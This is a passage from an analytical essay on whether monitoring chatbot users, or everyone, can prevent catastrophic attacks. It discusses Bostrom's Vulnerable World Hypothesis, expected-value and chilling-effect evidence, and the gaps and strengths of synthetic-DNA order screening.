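Monitoring can be useful without covering everyone. If the most capable models are available only from companies that check their users, a plotter must either risk detection or use a weaker model. Running a large model privately takes money and some technical skill, and a weaker model makes mistakes more likely. These obstacles may be enough to stop an impulsive or incompetent person.

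Monitoring is much less of an obstacle to a government or a well-funded group such as Aum Shinrikyo, which could probably have bought a few servers as easily as it bought chemicals. They are also more likely to be able to carry out a very large attack. Monitoring may therefore prevent many smaller crimes but do much less to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's misuse report offers some evidence that convenience matters, since dozens of criminals and spies used Claude even though open-weight models were available. But the report covers only Claude's users, so it doesn't show how many people chose another model instead or how dangerous they were.

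The argument about time is stronger. Shavit thought the largest training runs were the most likely to produce new abilities that society would need time to adapt to. If developers restrict access to the resulting models, defenders get a head start that lasts until an open-weight model catches up.

A delay by itself reduces the risk only slightly. Suppose plotters with unmonitored access to a certain ability have a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster with it. Delaying their access by six months reduces the total risk by about half a percentage point. After that, the yearly risk is the same as it would have been without the delay, unless someone has used the six months to build defences.

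Six months could make a large difference in computer security. Defenders with early access to a powerful model can find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers have a model that can find them. Some organisations will install the fixes late or not at all, but many could install them in time. Biological defences usually take longer. In six months, a government might persuade more DNA manufacturers to screen their orders, but it could not build new vaccine factories or replace the ventilation in public buildings.

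Policies on compute might also lengthen the delay. A developer has to train an open-weight model before anyone can download it, and these schemes can detect large training runs. A government could require safety tests before the developer released the weights. This would work only where the government had authority over the developer, and many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. American restrictions on renting chips to those companies might slow them down, but might also encourage them to depend on Chinese chips that American officials can't track.

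Once a model's weights are public, regulators cannot recall them by imposing rules on cloud providers. Shavit acknowledged that people could copy a model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Preventing misuse would then mean monitoring what people do on their own computers, which he considered "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

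## The case for monitoring everyone to prevent catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the best-known argument for being able to watch everyone. He asked what should happen if only constant surveillance would prevent a catastrophe, but he did not conclude that governments should watch everyone.

### Bostrom's three premises

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

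Bostrom's first premise is that some future technology may let a small group, or many people acting separately, devastate civilisation, which he defines as killing at least 15% of the world's population or more than halving the world economy for over a decade. A city-destroying bomb that anyone could make would be enough, because hundreds of people would each use one. So would a pathogen able to kill billions, even if five people with some skill needed a year to make it. He leaves open whether such a technology exists, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that none does.

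The second premise is that somebody would use it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even if they were certain they'd be caught. That would be over 8,000 people today.

The third is that only extremely effective preventive policing could stop them all. Scientists elsewhere would rediscover a suppressed idea, and governments cannot confiscate all the world's glass and metal. States would therefore have to watch people closely enough to catch anyone who started preparing an attack. Every state would have to take part, since plotters could move to one that refused.

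The policing would have to be nearly perfect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to attack would reduce the risk by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take thousands of attackers or just one. The same logic applies to monitoring that stops half of them. Suppose 8,000 people would act, and the number of successful attackers needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 8,000, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100. If monitoring stops a share *s* of the attackers, the share of the risk it removes is roughly

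ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln 8,000

| Share of attackers stopped | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 99% | 51% |
| 99.9% | 77% |

Monitoring that stopped nine in ten attackers would be a great success against ordinary terrorism, but in Bostrom's scenario it would leave about three-quarters of the risk. His argument therefore leads to monitoring far more intrusive than any programme that reviewers have examined.

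The argument also applies only to some disasters. Watching citizens does little to stop a government from launching a nuclear war, and Bostrom thinks stronger control at home might even make wars between states worse.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance might look like, and deliberately gives its parts Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. AI software classifies the wearer's activity. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors.

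Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output. The $140 is hypothetical; he did not derive it from the cost of equipment and staff. Monitoring 8.2 billion people at that price would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

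Monitoring would also need to be accurate. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people would flag about a thousand of them for each plotter, ten times the number Bostrom suggests the public would accept.

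Bostrom recognises that such a system could keep despots in power and make ordinary people timid. He considers building it in advance without fully using it, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent organisations to approve each use might reduce the danger. He also argues that a careful project started in calm times could prevent a worse one started in a panic. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

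### Extensions and objections

Michael Nielsen (2023), a scientist and writer, connected Bostrom's hypothesis with the risk from superintelligent AI. An AI that could find dangerous technologies quickly would make the first premise more likely. But Nielsen also set out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis" and sketched a kind of "provably beneficial surveillance". If outsiders could verify that a monitoring system searched only for an agreed list of dangers, some objections to it would be weaker, though they would still have to agree on the list.

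The economist Robin Hanson doubts the first premise. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he warned against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases. The lack of such data is a good reply to anyone who says the danger is already growing, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose black ball could arrive without warning. The trial in which Claude improved people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon is some evidence of a trend, though it measured written plans and not damage.

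Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, prioritises preventing totalitarianism, partly because more surveillance could itself radicalise people. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers under a brutal regime and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Under the assumptions behind the table above, if monitoring stopped 90% of attackers but tripled the number of people willing to attack, it would remove 13% of the risk instead of 26%. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

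*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects surveillance as a remedy. Commenters objected that it overstated what Bostrom proposed, and its author admitted being "a little sloppy" on this point. Others argue that vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could also defeat a terrible pathogen. Bostrom accepts that good defences would end a vulnerability, but they might not be ready in time.

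### Expected lives saved

An expected-value calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Monitoring is worth having if

p × r × H > C

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe each year, *r* is the share of that risk that monitoring removes, *H* is the harm a catastrophe would do, and *C* is the yearly cost of monitoring, including harm to innocent people.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people, and monitoring cuts this risk by 1%. It then saves

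0.001 × 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100 expected lives a year

At $10 million a life, saving 100 expected lives a year is worth $1 billion a year. A programme to scan AI conversations might well cost less than that. The panopticon would cost $1.15 trillion. Even if it removed the whole risk, it would save 10,000 expected lives, worth $100 billion, so it would not be worth the cost.

A disaster of the size Bostrom describes would kill about 1.2 billion people. At the same 0.1% chance a year, the expected annual loss is about 1.2 million lives, or $12 trillion, and the panopticon would pay for itself if it removed a tenth of the risk. Whether its cost seems reasonable therefore depends mainly on how large a catastrophe one thinks possible.

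The 1% is the least certain number. No one has measured how much monitoring reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and years without one provide very little evidence. A supporter can therefore choose 1% and a sceptic 0.01%, and neither can prove the other wrong. This uncertainty doesn't justify setting the figure to zero. If there is a one in ten chance that monitoring removes 1% of the risk, and it otherwise does nothing, it saves ten expected lives a year. The figure could also be negative, if false alarms drew investigators away from better leads.

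This uncertainty makes testing valuable. Suppose a programme's downsides are as bad as losing 50 lives a year, and it is equally likely to save 100 lives a year or none. On average, its benefits equal its downsides. If a test could reveal whether the programme worked, the government would keep it only if it did, for an average gain of 25 lives a year. No test can directly measure the effect on catastrophes, but hired attackers can measure how often a detector misses them.

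### The risk of lasting repression

The calculation changes again if monitoring makes lasting repression slightly more likely. Suppose a repressive government rules 300 million people for 50 years, and each year under it is worth 10% less to them than a year of freedom. The total loss equals 1.5 billion years of life, or 30 million deaths if an average victim of an attack loses 50 years. Monitoring would then only have to raise the chance of such a government by one in 300,000 each year to cancel the 100 lives saved.

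| Assumptions about monitoring | Net expected lives saved a year |
|---|---|
| Removes 1% of the risk | 100 |
| One in ten chance of removing 1%, otherwise no effect | 10 |
| Removes 1%, but adds a 1 in 300,000 yearly chance of lasting repression | 0 |
| Removes 1%, but adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of lasting repression | −200 |

Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the calculation cannot show whether monitoring is worthwhile. Someone who thinks free countries would easily recover from repression will also calculate a much smaller loss from it.

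Existing surveillance programmes offer some evidence of how repression could happen. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites the political scientist Steven Feldstein's view that even democracies with strong oversight "frequently fail to protect individual rights" in these programmes. The FBI, for example, improperly searched for protesters, though auditors found the errors and Congress tightened the rules. Such errors may go uncorrected in countries without strong courts or a free press.

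The cost of staff also used to limit repression. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had a large network of informants and about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance on this scale. A government with AI would also rely on fewer people, any of whom might refuse an order or leak it.

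Monitoring by a chatbot company is less dangerous than a state's monitoring of everyone because the company cannot arrest anyone and its customers can leave. But a later government could demand any conversations the company had stored.

### Self-censorship

Monitoring can also do harm without being abused, if people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for this effect by tracking the monthly readership of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, before and after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013. The articles covered subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security listed as related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack".

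Readership fell by more than 30% immediately after the disclosures. The fall was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had distorted the trend because its readership surged during two wars in Gaza. Readership of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 views a month before the disclosures, but fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

Self-censorship explains only part of this fall. Readership of the whole English Wikipedia fell by 15% in the same month, leaving about ten percentage points that the disclosures could explain. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may also have drawn extra readers to articles on terrorism, so part of the fall could have been a return to normal.

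Penney compared the 30 articles most likely to worry readers with others on security agencies, infrastructure and popular subjects. The sensitive articles lost about 26% of their readers, while those on infrastructure lost only 2%. The comparison with articles on security agencies is less clear. They lost 19% in one version of the analysis, which is not much less than 26% but was not statistically significant. After a correction for similarity between neighbouring months, they lost 7% and the sensitive articles lost 25%. The results fit self-censorship well, but they come from one event and a fairly small set of articles. Penney still calls them "clear and compelling evidence" in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, a chapter of a later book.

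A randomised experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 people 19 prompts over six weeks and randomly exposed them to accounts of how organisations collect and analyse people's data. These accounts made participants less comfortable seeking information and sharing opinions online. Feeling less comfortable doesn't necessarily mean behaving differently, and Daoust Braun and colleagues (2026) note that effects in this field tend to be small. Small effects could still matter across billions of people. They may matter more under authoritarian governments, where Karpa (2025) finds that belief in surveillance alone can help sustain control over information.

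There is little evidence yet on whether monitoring makes chatbot users censor themselves. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that about a third of users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, but only 25% of respondents knew that the government could subpoena their chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in such findings. If the findings are roughly right, many people may be speaking freely because they don't know who could read their chats. AI companies could repeat Penney's test by counting lawful questions on sensitive subjects before and after a well-publicised arrest.

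A company that wants to deter plotters has to tell people it is watching, but the warning may also frighten someone who wants to talk about suicide or an abusive husband.

### What cheap reading changes

Many earlier objections to mass monitoring were based on the assumption that humans had to check the results. AI can now read every conversation and review every alarm, and it will probably become cheaper and more accurate.

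Software could save reviewers' time. Suppose it judged each of the 8.2 billion people wearing the panopticon's devices once every waking hour and raised a false alarm 0.05% of the time, about the flag rate of Anthropic's best biological classifiers. That would produce 66 million false alarms a day. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 1.4 million human officers a day, which the world could afford. A second AI system might dismiss most of the alarms, so that fewer officers were needed.

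Reading more text does not help if the text doesn't reveal what the user intends, as is the case with many questions about viruses. The panopticon would do better because it would show what people did next, and someone assembling Bostrom's imaginary bomb from glass and metal would be easy to recognise. But growing a virus for a weapon may look much like growing one for a vaccine. Bostrom says surveillance would work only if the relevant actions could be observed and distinguished from permitted ones.

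Chatbot monitoring also misses plotters who don't use monitored chatbots. They could rely on books, their own expertise or open-weight models run on their own computers. If 60% of plotters used monitored chatbots and the companies stopped 99% of those, they would stop about 59% of all plotters. By the formula above, that would remove only about 10% of the risk of the kind of catastrophe Bostrom fears. Improving the detector from 99% to 100% would hardly reduce the risk further.

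Someone then has to act on the alarm. If one in a hundred of the panopticon's false alarms led to a police visit, officers would make about 660,000 pointless visits a day. AI could help the police decide which visits to make first, but they would still need legal grounds and enough officers. A computerised search had already picked out the Manchester bomber, and faster software would not have brought forward the meeting about him.

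### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Bostrom suggests beginning with narrower measures, such as running background checks in some laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA. Scientists order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Many companies compare that sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins before making the DNA, and also check who the customer is.

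This screening covers every order but doesn't affect the vast majority of people, who never buy DNA. It can also work regardless of which AI model a plotter used. A false alarm usually means a delay and some questions about the customer's laboratory, which is much less intrusive than a search of private conversations.

Tests have found serious gaps in the screening of DNA orders. With the FBI's approval, the MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the DNA, partly because American law allowed companies to sell such fragments. In 2025 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft scientists, reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After software makers updated their programs, the programs caught an average of about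 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers had not made the redesigned toxins, so they did not know how many would have been dangerous.

These failures are worrying, but researchers could find them by placing orders and running sequences through the software, then help companies fix them and test again. Testing whether a chatbot monitor can recognise a real plotter is much harder, because hired testers only pretend to have his intentions.

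Screening DNA orders would not stop every biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo grew natural bacteria, and an anthrax researcher such as Ivins already had anthrax, so neither needed synthetic DNA. A plotter could also look for a company that does not screen, or buy a machine to make the DNA himself. Governments could require all sellers to screen orders and manufacturers to build the checks into their machines. That would still monitor far fewer people than mass surveillance would.
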